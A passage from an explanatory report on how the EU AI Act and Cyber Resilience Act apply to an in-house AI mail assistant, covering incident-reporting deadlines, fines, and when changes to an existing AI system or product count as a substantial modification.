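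| The same | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms are not fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

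Neither law would require much of the mail assistant as it stands. It is probably not high-risk, and the company built it for its own staff and has never supplied it to anyone else. If the company started using it to sort job applications after December 2027, that new use would probably be high-risk, and the company could not expect the exemption for old systems to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act would become relevant if the company sold the assistant as a program for customers to install. Software that customers only use remotely usually falls outside that Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance. Many website chatbots would therefore fall outside it as well.

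What counts as a significant change under the AI Act is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a change of operating system or software architecture among changes that may affect compliance and so make a high-risk system a new one. By that standard, moving a recruitment agent to a design like CaMeL would probably count because it replaces the architecture, but removing a few permissions probably would not. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described the Commission's guidelines on the subject as still in development.

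The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) announces non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples. An update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. According to a summary by the compliance site Sorena, earlier answers from the Commission gave the example of a smart television that gains control of other devices in the home through an update. A mail program that could make payments after an update would be a similar case.

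The two laws differ most in how much of an old product must comply after it is changed. A significant change brings a high-risk AI system under all the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including a conformity assessment, which gives the provider of an old recruitment system a reason not to change its architecture. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, only the part of the old product that the manufacturer has substantially modified has to comply. The Commission clarified this after manufacturers complained that a security update might otherwise bring duties for the whole product, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). The coalition represents companies with an interest in lighter duties, but on this point anyone who wants old products repaired shares that interest.

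The Cyber Resilience Act also allows for products designed before its rules applied but first put on the market afterwards. The manufacturer must assess the risks but, according to Orrick, need not redesign the product if its existing protections deal with them adequately. Compliance therefore depends more on whether a product is secure than on when its makers began to think about security.

ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. The Commission's guidance is stricter and does not let manufacturers use either as the measure of acceptable risk. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose before selling it. For an assistant that reads strangers' email, that could mean selling it without the ability to send email.
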